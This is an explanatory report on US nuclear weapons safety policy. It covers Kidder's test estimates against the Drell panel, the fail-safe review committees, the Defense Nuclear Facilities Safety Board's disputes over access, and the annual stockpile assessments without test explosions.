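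Kidder saw no need for significantly more tests than the weapons already in development required. Engineers could replace old arming components without a test, because the components are far enough outside the nuclear package that replacing them would not change its performance. A mechanical safing device could protect an older warhead until it was retired. Von Hippel gave the example of a neutron-absorbing wire that would sit inside the hollow plutonium core until a mechanism pulled it out shortly before the warhead reached its target. Such a device can prevent a nuclear yield even if the explosive detonates at several points, but the blast would still scatter the plutonium.

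He was also less troubled than the panel by the W88. Submarine warheads are less exposed to accidents than bombs on aircraft, and the safety tests to date suggested to him that the W88 met the existing requirements without insensitive explosive. But he thought the Navy was obliged to handle and load these warheads with greater care because they were exempt from using the safer explosive. On Fascell's last question, he said designers could often fit an existing warhead to a new missile, as long as the new conditions did not overstress it. This would save money and reduce testing, but the missile's designers would have to accept the yield and size of a warhead made for another weapon.

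Senator Edward Kennedy and four other members of Congress, including Fascell, wanted a fuller study. On 19 November 1990 they asked Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, to give Kidder access to the laboratory's staff, data and test records, and to the briefing material the Drell panel had received. They asked for a public report, with secret appendices if necessary, to serve as an independent "peer review" of the panel's report, which had not yet come out. Kidder finished his report on 26 July 1991.

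### How many tests the improvements would take

Kidder graded every warhead type by its safety features. An A meant that the warhead had the modern arming system, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit, and a B meant that it had the first two but not the fire-resistant pit. A C generally meant that it had only the arming system, and a D meant that it had none of the three. The only A-grade weapons the government was not retiring were the W87 warhead of the MX land-based missile and the B83 bomb.

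He then estimated how many nuclear tests would raise the whole stockpile to a B or an A by 1995. He assumed an average of six tests to give a warhead type insensitive explosive, and three to add a fire-resistant pit to a type that already had the explosive. The number of tests depended mostly on how many old weapons remained.

| Retirement schedule | Tests to bring every type to at least a B | Tests to bring every type to an A |
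|---|---|---|
| Existing schedule | 13 types × 6 = 78, or about 80 | 78 + (7 types × 3) = 99, or about 100 |
| All retirements planned before 2000 completed before 1995 | 3 types × 6 = 18, or about 20 | 18 + (6 types × 3) = 36, or about 40 |

On the faster schedule, which also assumed that the Army's short-range weapons would be retired, only three types would lack insensitive explosive: the W76 and W88 on Trident missiles and the W78 on the Minuteman III. Kidder thought the W87 might replace the W78, and either the W87 or the nuclear parts of the SRAM II's warhead might replace the W88. Only the W76 would then need a new design. He allowed six tests for the new design and two for each of the two existing designs, ten in all, which gave his published range of 10 to 20.

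He called the figures rough, and they depend heavily on the average of six tests per type. The totals would halve if designers needed only half as many tests, and rise if the new designs proved troublesome. His estimate also left out the tests needed for weapons still in development.

Kidder distinguished between testing to find a fault and testing to install a remedy. Checking that a warhead is safe if its explosive detonates at one point takes very little nuclear yield, and he thought a limit equivalent to one-hundredth of a ton of high explosive would be enough. Los Alamos had done 35 such experiments with modified warheads during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and the largest yield was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound. Three-dimensional computer models could suggest the most dangerous point at which to start the detonation, but he considered them too crude to certify a warhead.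 Installing a new explosive changes how a warhead works, so designers would need at least one test of its first stage and often a much larger test of the complete weapon. A treaty that allowed only tiny explosions would therefore have let the laboratories look for a fault like the W79's but not fit the remaining missile warheads with newly designed insensitive explosive.

### Where Kidder and the panel differed

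Kidder and the panel disagreed most clearly about fire-resistant pits. Kidder found that 84 per cent of past nuclear weapon accidents had involved aircraft and concluded that the simplest remedy was to keep the weapons away from aircraft hazards. He proposed a peacetime ban on flying nuclear weapons, and on keeping them aboard aircraft that were refuelling, starting their engines or standing near a working runway. The ban would cost far less than rebuilding thousands of weapons, but it would protect people only while it was in force. The panel was worried about hurried loading in a crisis, when commanders would be most likely to suspend the ban.

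Kidder was also sceptical of the hardened plutonium capsule that the panel wanted designers to study. Early American bombs had used a removable capsule, which a crew member inserted by hand on the way to the target. From 1952 an electric screw-jack inserted it on some weapons, and in 1957 designers replaced removable capsules with pits sealed inside the explosive. Kidder said the laboratories had worked on modern versions for at least 15 years without a practical result. Such a warhead would be larger, heavier and probably less dependable, and developing it would take a great many nuclear tests. He did agree with the panel that the government should reconsider the 1968 rule against relying on a safing device.

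Kidder thought the panel had looked too narrowly at Trident. It called for a thorough examination of the Trident II with its W88 warheads, but the older Trident I missile also had conventional explosive in its W76 warheads and a motor that could detonate beside them, and the Navy had deployed far more of these. By 1991 he supported a thorough examination of the W88 as well, a somewhat more cautious position than in his reply to Fascell.

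Kidder did not study how the departments should organise safety reviews, but von Hippel saw little disagreement between him and the panel about the existing hazards or the short-term repairs. Von Hippel traced the main difference to their attitudes to a test ban. Kidder considered a ban an important goal, while the panel did not discuss one or estimate how many nuclear tests its recommendations would require. Von Hippel also suspected that the panel feared a plutonium accident might turn the public against nuclear deterrence, as it had turned against nuclear power. If he was right, political judgement affected how much safety both Kidder and the panel thought was enough.

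### Safety in the argument over nuclear testing

Opponents of a test ban had changed their main argument twice by 1990. From about 1961 to 1978, von Hippel recalled, they argued that the Soviet Union could hide small tests in huge underground caverns that would muffle the shock. When the Carter administration seemed close to solving that problem, they argued that warheads would become unreliable. As the Cold War ended, safety became the laboratories' leading argument.

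The W79 strengthened that argument because nuclear tests had confirmed the shell's fault. On 9 July 1990 Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, wrote to Kennedy that the recent revelations showed why the country needed tests to find and correct weaknesses. He argued that without testing, the government could not be sure the stockpile was safe or make it safer.

Supporters of a test ban used the same evidence to argue for a short, final series of tests. Kidder recommended a joint programme to bring the stockpile up to modern standards by 1996, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due for review in 1995 and he did not want safety problems to keep the United States out of a test ban that might follow. He also challenged a common reason for open-ended testing, writing that safety faults generally come from the original design, whereas ageing mostly harms reliability.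 When the explosive in the Poseidon missile's W68 warhead deteriorated, for example, the government had to rebuild every W68, but the warhead had not become less safe.

Both supporters and opponents of a nuclear test ban could cite the Drell panel's report. Better arming systems needed no nuclear tests, and the insensitive explosives already in use were well understood. But the panel also wanted an aggressive study of new designs built around safety, such as the plutonium capsule, and these designs might have required many years of nuclear testing. Von Hippel considered this recommendation the most troubling part of the report for anyone who wanted a ban by 1995.

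The 1992 law followed the idea of a final series of tests. It allowed up to 15, mainly for safety, between the end of a nine-month pause and a ban that would take effect in September 1996. That limit falls within Kidder's range of 10 to 20, although this does not prove that he persuaded Congress. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993, and the government never carried out any of the permitted tests. The W76, W78 and W88 all stayed in service with conventional explosive. Testing ended, as supporters of a ban wanted, but without the safety programme that Kidder had attached to it.

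### The Failsafe and Risk Reduction committee, 1990 to 1992

The next independent review dealt more with control than with accidents. Cheney chartered a Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Fail-safe measures guard against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. The committee had to judge whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order quickly and reliably. These aims can conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue crew might also stop a crew with an authorised order.

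Three working groups and five study groups supported the committee. To keep some independence, it took briefings from experts outside government, used red teams and recorded disagreements with the study groups' results, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American organisation that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers. The government has released only a redacted version of the report, and most of its findings and recommendations remain secret.

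One recommendation did lead to a visible change. The Drell panel had found that missile submarines lacked coded control devices, and the Kirkpatrick committee recommended adding them. Defense Department documents from 1994 and 1995 mention plans to do so, and the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997, four or five years after the committee reported.

Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, puts the committee's total at more than 50 steps. The public can follow very few of them. For example, the committee studied devices that would destroy a missile or bomb after a mistaken launch, but there is little public information about what it recommended or whether anyone acted on it.

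Accounts differ on who started the review. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a European Leadership Network paper, says Congress mandated it and later received a secret briefing on the results. Andreasen says the Bush administration began it at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, and NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes it as Cheney's decision, with Nunn's strong support. Nunn now co-chairs NTI, so NTI has some reason to emphasise his part, but Cheney's charter fits this version better than Berghofer's. If so, the committee answered to the department whose systems it reviewed, unlike the Drell panel, which answered to Congress.

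### The review that Congress ordered for fiscal 2022

Congress ordered another fail-safe review in the defence act for fiscal 2022, which became law in December 2021. As Andreasen quotes it, the act required the Defense Secretary to arrange an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, conducted much like the Kirkpatrick committee's. The review covered the weapons, the command and communications systems, and the network that warns of an attack. Congress was concerned about new threats, including cyber attacks and threats in space.

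The review appears to be finished. Andreasen expected results in autumn 2024, and Berghofer wrote that it ended shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review was completed in 2024 and that Congress was briefed. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed. NTI may know better, since it had worked with Congress to obtain the review, but neither account gives a date for a briefing or names anyone who attended.

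It is not publicly established who conducted the review. Berghofer calls the reviewers semi-independent third parties with access to secret information. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), a summary of a meeting in New Delhi, describes such reviewers as experts and former officials with no part in daily nuclear operations. Neither source names anyone. NTI's fact sheet says that the law required a federal advisory committee, which would normally have a public charter, but the passage that Andreasen quotes asks only for a review conducted in a similar manner.

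The government does not appear to have published any of the findings, even in summary. In February 2025 the New Delhi summary described both the scope and the findings as secret, and Berghofer found that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or its plans for the results. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that in October 2025 NTI still intended to press the government to implement the findings. Without a public list of recommendations like the Drell panel's, people outside the government cannot check whether it has implemented them.

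## How does a public safety board oversee secret weapons plants?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) sends its own engineers into the Energy Department's weapons plants, where they can read classified records, and it publishes unclassified findings. Its advice does not bind the department, but by the board's account the department cooperated fully for most of three decades. Since late 2025 the arrangement has nearly broken down. The board has only one of its five members, cannot issue recommendations, and has reported the worst access problems in its history.

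### Why Congress wanted an outside body

During the Cold War the government put weapons production ahead of safety and kept independent inspectors out of the plants. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), which introduces a briefing by critics of the Department of Energy, describes serious harm to plant workers, nearby communities and the environment. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl weakened public trust in nuclear operators generally, and members of Congress began to doubt that the department could judge the safety of its own plants.

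Congress created the board in 1988 as an agency outside the Department of Energy. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) suggests that Congress may have been tacitly admitting that internal overseers might put production ahead of safety. Two years later, the Drell panel, a temporary body, made much the same complaint about the officials who reviewed warhead safety.

### What the law gives the board

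The board has five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. They serve five-year terms and lead a staff of about 110, roughly two-thirds of whom do technical work. The board and its staff oversee about 100 facilities at ten sites.

The board has four main functions. It reviews the department's safety standards and how the sites apply them. It investigates events and practices that may harm public health, including the health of workers. It analyses how the department designs, builds, runs and closes its facilities, and it recommends improvements to the Energy Secretary.

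The Atomic Energy Act requires the Secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the places, people and information that the board considers necessary. The board explained in a letter to the Secretary on 29 April 2026 that he may refuse someone access only if they lack the right clearance or do not need the access for their duties (DNFSB 2026). This legal right is far stronger than the Drell panel's access, which rested on a promise of cooperation.

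The board cannot write regulations, impose penalties or otherwise enforce its views, and its influence comes mainly from publicity. It must publish its recommendations for public comment, and the Secretary of Energy can reject them only on the record. The board also reports to Congress each year on its recommendations and any remaining safety problems.

### Weapons plants but not weapon designs

The law excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the board's functions, but its next sentence entitles the board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The board reads the two sentences to mean that it oversees the assembly, disassembly and testing of weapons, but not their original design or their safety in military service. It can therefore ask whether workers at Pantex take a W88 apart safely, but it cannot judge whether the Navy should have accepted conventional explosive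 in that warhead.

The boundary is sometimes hard to draw. Pantex workers connect electrical testers to nuclear explosives while assembling or repairing them, and a faulty tester could send current where it should not go. The testers are plant equipment, but anyone judging their safety needs to know how the weapon responds to stray electricity. In early 2026 the board's staff asked for 33 documents on the testers, 13 of which were at Sandia. NNSA supported two meetings, then paused its help on 11 March while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction.

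A second limit is that the board has authority only over "defense nuclear facilities", while the weapons sites also contain many buildings that are not nuclear or do not serve defence. Documents about a site often cover both kinds of building, so each side can reasonably claim an interest in the same page.

### From a staff finding to the Secretary's answer

The board's staff start most reviews. Resident inspectors watch daily operations at five sites, including Los Alamos and Pantex, and other engineers follow the remaining five from a distance. Workers and members of the public can also report concerns. One such report led to a formal investigation of how the department makes and checks the parts that keep nuclear explosives safe at Pantex. In October 2025 the board sent the department the results, which listed 19 opportunities to improve safety.

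For a larger technical question, the staff send the site a written agenda and a request for documents, then meet the site's engineers. If the staff still see a problem, they take it to the board members. At least three members must be in office for a formal vote, and a majority of those taking part decides.

The board usually sends a letter first. In fiscal 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports, and ten of them required the department to report back. In one case, the designers of a plutonium plant planned for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and leave before they received any radiation. The board noted that the designers of the department's other plutonium plants had not relied on this assumption, and asked for a written explanation and a briefing.

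More serious problems lead to a formal recommendation. The latest, from January 2024, concerns the movement of radioactive materials within Los Alamos. The laboratory has to identify the accidents that could happen on its roads and explain how it would prevent them or limit the harm. The board found that the laboratory had not analysed some plausible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff, and that its safety controls were inadequate. It asked the department to correct the laboratory's safety document and to strengthen the department's own rules for on-site transport, which apply at every site.

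The board must assess the risk and the technical and economic feasibility of what it recommends. The Secretary then accepts or rejects the recommendation in writing. If the department agrees to act, it writes an implementation plan listing what it will deliver, and the board checks off each item. This stage can take years. In July 2026 the board was still waiting for items from the department's plan for a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements.

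The board can also continue to pursue a safety concern after the department rejects its recommendation. In 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at the Savannah River buildings that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. It was concerned that an accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. The department rejected the recommendation but did some work on the safety systems, and in October 2023 the board began to require a yearly report and briefing on its progress. The department missed the report due on 4 April 2026.

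### The plutonium building at Los Alamos

The longest-running dispute concerns Plutonium Facility 4, or PF-4, the building at Los Alamos where workers make new pits. The government built it almost 50 years ago for research, and Congress now wants it to make at least 30 pits a year by 2030. It stands on a system of faults. In the accident that most worries officials, an earthquake would knock over glove boxes, the sealed enclosures in which workers handle plutonium. The plutonium would catch fire, other safety systems would fail, and smoke would carry fine particles out of the building.

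The board and the department disagree about how to keep the particles inside the building. The board wants active confinement, in which powered ventilation draws air through filters, with equipment that can be relied on in an accident. The department favours passive confinement, which relies largely on the building itself and may let some unfiltered air escape. For decades the board urged the department to upgrade the ventilation. In 2022 the department said the upgrade was too expensive, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says*.

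The building has become safer in other ways. Workers are installing a new fire suppression system and have made some glove boxes earthquake-resistant. But on 10 October 2025 the board published a review of NNSA's safety analysis and concluded that the department was putting new production capacity ahead of safety projects, some of which were late. The board also found that parts of the analysis "depend on assumptions that cannot be technically verified" (quoted in Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

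The importance of the ventilation depends on how much harm an accident would cause. In 2008 the department published a contractor's scenario in which fire engulfs all the plutonium thought to be in the building. In a later peer-reviewed study, a team led by Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, used the government's method and got a similar average death toll, then changed the assumptions.

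| Estimate for PF-4 | Plutonium that escapes | Weather | Eventual cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, 2008 | Just over 1 kg | Average result | 9 |
| Philippe's study, smaller particles | About the same | One night in October 2022 | Up to 210 |
| Philippe's study, larger release | Just over 5 kg | The same night | About 1,000 |

Philippe's team used hourly weather data for all of 2022, which gave 8,760 possible accidents, one for each hour. They also drew on evidence from fires at Rocky Flats, where the escaping particles were about one-fifth the size the government had assumed. Smaller particles travel further and stay in the lungs longer. The government's assumptions came from a handbook based on data from the 1960s to the 1980s, before researchers published these findings.

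The government's nine deaths are an average, while the larger numbers describe one night with unfavourable winds, so the figures are not directly comparable. Steven Hanna, a meteorologist who took no part in the study, told KUNM that the team had chosen the best software but had not treated statistical uncertainty as fully as it could have. Two foundations that support arms control research paid for the study. NNSA replied that PF-4 has several redundant layers of protection and is one of the safest places in the country to be in a natural disaster. That reply addresses the likelihood of a release, not its severity, which Philippe's team had studied.

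The criticism of the particle size seems to be the strongest part of the study, because it rests on measurements from real fires at a plant that did the same work. But outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Los Alamos keeps its current safety analysis private. The board's staff are among the few people outside the department who can compare that analysis with the building. They have made the weaknesses public through their reviews but have not persuaded the department to pay for the ventilation.

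### What the public can read

The board publishes its recommendations, correspondence with the department, members' votes and hearing records. It also regularly publishes weekly and monthly staff reports from the sites. These reports are short and often mundane, but a reader can use them to follow one plant for years. They also record disputes with the department. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) notes that staff inspected buildings there on 16 April and met a government lawyer the same day to discuss why officials had begun to refuse them information.

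The law bars the board from publishing protected information, including records of the department's internal deliberations. The board may therefore state a conclusion in a public letter without giving the evidence for it. Readers have to trust that the board's engineers have seen that evidence, so the engineers' access to it matters to the public as well as to the board.

In the summer of 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board stopped posting its weekly, monthly and other technical reports while it worked with the Department of Energy on what it called a document sensitivity review, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The board continued to publish its complaints to Congress, but the suspension interrupted the most regular public source of information about conditions inside the plants.

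### Complaints about cost, delay and management

The department's best-documented complaint about cost concerns PF-4's ventilation. The department has also tried to reduce the burden of safety rules on pit production. In August 2025 NNSA's acting administrator set up a team to speed up pit production. The team's tasks included reducing the requirements for safety analysis and re-examining the controls against accidental chain reactions. The department evidently thinks some of these requirements take more time than they are worth.

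The board answers that early warnings save time, because a design flaw is cheaper to correct before construction. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of groups that campaigns for strict oversight, claims that the board's recommendations have saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by giving the department reasons to change or abandon planned buildings. Savings from accidents that did not happen are hard to verify. Savings from abandoned building plans are easier to check, but Shetty's account of the claim gives no examples.

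The board's own management also deserved criticism. In 2018 the National Academy of Public Administration and the board's inspector general both found the board dysfunctional. They mainly blamed bitter divisions among its members, which had damaged morale and made people outside the agency doubt that it could do its job. GAO found in 2025 that the board had since fully carried out 36 of 41 recommendations on its management. A measure of staff engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. But almost 60 per cent of the board's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review.

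### The dispute over Order 140.1

In May 2018, while the board was weak, the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the board. The order let the department decide whether a request fell within the board's jurisdiction, and it allowed officials to withhold drafts and other records of internal deliberation. At a public hearing, the deputy energy secretary tried to reassure the board that it would keep its access, but the members were not convinced, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*.

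Congress sided with the board in the defence act for fiscal 2020, which narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirmed that the board may see deliberative records as long as it does not publish them. GAO later concluded that the order had wrongly given the department a decision that belonged to the board. The department revised the order, but the department and the board still interpreted the new version differently. In February 2022 they signed a memorandum of understanding on access and communication, and added more detail that June.

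This settlement held for more than three years. The board had no refusals to report for the first half of 2022 (Exchange Monitor, *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022*, 2022), and it told Congress the same about the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025).

### From five members to one

The board last had all five members in 2017. It lacked its three-member quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The term of the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, ended on 18 October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left Patricia Lee, a specialist in radiation protection, as the only member.

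Part of the cause was a change Congress made in the same act that strengthened the board's access. It stopped members from staying on after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. Officials said the aim was to remove members who would not work together. But each five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, and confirmation can take more than a year. Lee, for example, took her seat nearly two years into her term.

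With one member, the board cannot issue recommendations or hold formal hearings. Its engineers still inspect the plants and write to the department. On 17 October 2025, the day before Summers's term ended, the board told the Secretary that Summers had delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department. GAO explained that the law limits the board to essentially non-binding advice after a year without a quorum. That year ended on 31 January 2026.

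The two agencies disagree about how far the department must still cooperate with the board. Energy Department officials told GAO that the empty seats did not affect their daily dealings with the board, but by April 2026 some career officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer certain requests. The board replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members it has. The text of the access provision supports the board, but a single member has much less political influence than five confirmed experts from both parties.

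President Trump had announced no nominees by the summer of 2026, although the board had sent the White House a list of possible candidates. The White House did, however, request $45 million for the board in fiscal 2027, up from the $42 million that Congress had provided the year before.

### The second dispute over access

On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office, sent new instructions to site managers. Managers who thought a request might fall outside the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the question to headquarters. They were never to provide draft standards or deliberative records. The new instructions overrode any existing orders that conflicted with them.

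The officials defended this as a return to the limits Congress had set. They wrote that the board only advises, that its staff have no authority to direct work as it happens, and that the department has its own duty to protect the president's and the Secretary's internal deliberations. They were right that the board cannot give orders and has no authority over non-nuclear buildings. Their case for withholding drafts is much weaker, because Congress had expressly forbidden the board to publish deliberative information, which would make little sense if the board could not receive such information. They also cited the exclusion of atomic weapon safety but left out the sentence that gives the board the weapon information it needs.

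Refusals followed quickly. In a report to Congress on 10 July 2026, DNFSB (2026) listed eight requests that the department had explicitly refused in the first half of the year, and many more that it had left unanswered. Among the refusals were:

- unredacted reports from NNSA's Nevada office, with material that officials judged not to concern defence nuclear facilities blacked out
- meetings and schedules for subcritical experiments, which are high-hazard work within the board's remit
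- the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules for two parts of Pantex

NNSA said the Pantex reviews were only for internal use. The board therefore knew that NNSA had exempted the two areas but could not check whether the reasons were sound. The board also had to abandon its review of the electrical testers. The Secretary had not replied to its April letter, so the board treated long silences as refusals.

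The department was changing its safety rules at the same time. In July the board complained that it had not seen many of the draft directives. On 13 August the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. The department says the project replaces procedural compliance with accountability for results. In a letter of 20 November published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories asked the department's acting inspector general to find out whether officials had tested the effect on safety and how much influence contractors had.

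The board still lacked full access to the Nevada site on 23 November 2026, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on the dispute in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and she could not stay on after that because the board has no quorum to preserve. Unless the Senate confirms someone else before then, the board will have no members.

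## How do the laboratories assess warheads each year without test explosions?

Every year the weapons laboratories take sample warheads apart, test the pieces, and use computer models checked against past nuclear tests to judge whether each type would still work. Each laboratory director reports the results in a secret letter that must reach the president and Congress unaltered, and must say whether the country needs a nuclear test. In May 2026 the Energy Secretary told the Senate that there was still no technical need for one. But the laboratories compare each warhead with its original requirements, so a weapon with a hazard that those requirements allowed can pass every year.

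### How a condition for a test ban became law

President Clinton ordered the annual assessments on 11 August 1995, the day he announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small. In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) said the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the weapons without tests. If the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told him that they could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type critical to deterrence, he would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to use the treaty's withdrawal clause and test. The assessment therefore began as a yearly check on whether the country could safely stay in a test ban.

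A committee of the Nuclear Weapons Council set out the first procedure for the annual assessments in June 1996, and the council updated it in March 1997. The assessments continued after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. Congress made them a legal duty in section 3141 of the defence act for fiscal 2003, which became law in December 2002. GAO explained that the act went further than the original procedure by requiring the laboratories to use red teams and the directors to name any nuclear tests that might be useful, even if they were not necessary.

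The provision was long section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, and many official documents still cite that number. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress repealed that section and moved its contents to section 6117 of title 10. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The main duties and dates stayed the same, as the current text in the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* shows.

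### One warhead's year

Los Alamos and Sandia, for example, share responsibility for the W88, the Trident warhead that worried the Drell panel, and write a joint technical report on it each year. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the yearly cycle at Los Alamos.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | NNSA sends the laboratories a tasking letter and a detailed schedule |
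| February | The Los Alamos director appoints a red team |
| March to July | The laboratories circulate three drafts of the W88 report to their own experts, NNSA, Livermore and the joint military and civilian group that manages the warhead |
| June | Strategic Command holds a meeting on the whole stockpile |
| Late July | Los Alamos and Sandia issue the final W88 report |
| August | The red team and a separate team from Livermore brief the Los Alamos director |
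| By 30 September | The director signs a letter covering all the Los Alamos weapons |
| By 1 December | The head of Strategic Command signs a separate letter |
| By 1 February | The two secretaries send the letters to the president |
| By 15 March | The president forwards them to Congress |

The directors' legal deadline is 1 December, and Los Alamos aims to finish two months early. Each cycle takes about 14 months, so it starts before the previous one ends.

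The W88 report summarises work that the laboratories were already doing. Nobody carries out experiments or calculations specially for it, so it can only be as good as that year's inspections and research. NNSA tries to keep the reports from turning into requests for money. GAO found that NNSA instructed the laboratories in its tasking letters not to use the reports to promote particular upgrades, facilities or technologies.

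### Taking warheads apart

Most of the new evidence comes from surveillance, the routine inspection of weapons taken from the stockpile. Officials choose weapons at random, and technicians take them apart and test the components. At least one of each weapon system goes through the Pantex plant for the assessment, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). Engineers there examine parts and material samples for signs of change. Sandia does most of its testing at a laboratory beside Pantex and at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada, according to Sandia Lab News' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons’ reliability* (2023).

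Some faults appear only when several stresses act at once, as they would on a warhead falling from space. Sandia's superfuge machine applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock together. Laura McGill, Sandia's director, said that hardware reacts differently under combined stresses than in separate tests. The military services also flight-test mock weapons under realistic conditions. Strategic Command sets the requirements for these flights, and the results affect how much confidence its commander can express.

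A small sample can miss an uncommon defect. If one warhead in ten has a particular fault, a sample of ten will include no faulty warheads about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The laboratories can partly compensate by combining many years of results, but a fault that develops with age may be absent from the earlier samples.

When an inspector finds something that could affect safety, security, reliability or performance, the laboratory may open a significant finding investigation. Its engineers look for the cause, estimate how the problem affects the stockpile, and recommend a repair if one is needed. The cause may be a manufacturing defect, the original design or ageing. Weapons change as they get older because of their own radiation, chemical reactions, and the vibration and temperature swings of handling. (Plutonium ageing became a large scientific question of its own, which JASON later reviewed.)

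Surveillance tests can also fall behind schedule. In 2007 GAO reported that limited capacity at Pantex had contributed to a backlog of tests, and that the backlog affected the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment. The laboratories had disclosed the problem in their annual reports, which were meant in part to describe any backlog.

### Experiments, simulations and old test data

An inspector who finds a small crack in a W88 component cannot tell by looking whether the warhead would still produce its full yield. The laboratories study such questions with experiments that produce no nuclear yield. In a hydrodynamic test, chemical explosives compress a mock-up of the pit while high-speed instruments record how the metal moves. Subcritical experiments use real nuclear material. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams told the Senate in May 2026 that his agency conducts more than a thousand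 tests of the stockpile a year without a nuclear explosion.

These experiments reproduce only parts of a nuclear detonation, so designers use computer simulations to calculate the rest. They check a simulation by running it on an old nuclear test and comparing its output with the measurements taken during the test. Los Alamos National Laboratory keeps tens of millions of records in a secret library, including drawings of the devices it tested and the data it collected. If the simulation reproduces the old tests well, designers can apply it with more confidence to a W88 with a cracked component or an ageing material.

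But past tests are an imperfect guide to aging weapons. In 1999 a panel created by Congress and chaired by John Foster, who also served on the Drell panel, pointed out that no test had involved a weapon many decades old, and that designers had repeated tests far too rarely to measure reliability statistically (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999, *FY 1999 Report*). The panel also warned that the models were engineering approximations fitted to existing data and might mislead outside the range of that data. Outside that range, a laboratory would have to ask whether it could believe the prediction at all, however good the predicted performance looked.

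The computers and experimental facilities have improved greatly since then, as Mason (2021) emphasised in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* when he was director of Los Alamos, so the 1999 criticism of the models is now weaker. The criticism of the test record still applies, because the country has conducted no full nuclear test since 1992. The Drell panel had already shown that models can be wrong when it found that two-dimensional ones had misjudged the accident risk of some warheads.

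### Margin and uncertainty

Los Alamos and Livermore use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to judge warheads from this evidence. They start with a watch list of the factors most critical to a warhead's performance. For each factor, they estimate the margin, which is the distance between the expected value and the point of failure. They also estimate the uncertainty, which is how far off that calculation could be. The margin should be comfortably larger than the uncertainty.

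An example with invented numbers shows why both the margin and the uncertainty matter. Suppose a warhead's first stage must release at least 100 units of energy to set off the second. The laboratory expects the first stage of a new warhead to release 130, so the margin is 30. The computer model could be wrong by 8 units, and variations in the materials could add another 6 units of error. If these two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(8² + 6²), or 10.

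Thirty years later, the expected energy has fallen only slightly. The model is a little better, but the laboratory has much less data on materials of that age.

| Invented figures, in units of energy | New warhead | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum needed | 100 | 100 |
| Expected | 130 | 128 |
| Margin | 30 | 28 |
| Uncertainty from the model | 8 | 7 |
| Uncertainty from the materials | 6 | 24 |
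| Combined uncertainty | 10 | 25 |
| Plausible range | 120 to 140 | 103 to 153 |
| Margin divided by uncertainty | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The older warhead still passes, since even the bottom of its plausible range is above 100. But a director would have good reason to worry, because the uncertainty has grown while the margin has barely changed. The margin was three times the uncertainty and is now only slightly larger than it. If the uncertainty grew by another four units, the laboratory could no longer rule out a failure.

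The laboratory could respond by studying old materials more closely, which might reduce the uncertainty, or by replacing parts to raise the expected energy. Improving the model would help very little here, because even a perfect model would leave an uncertainty of 24 from the materials.

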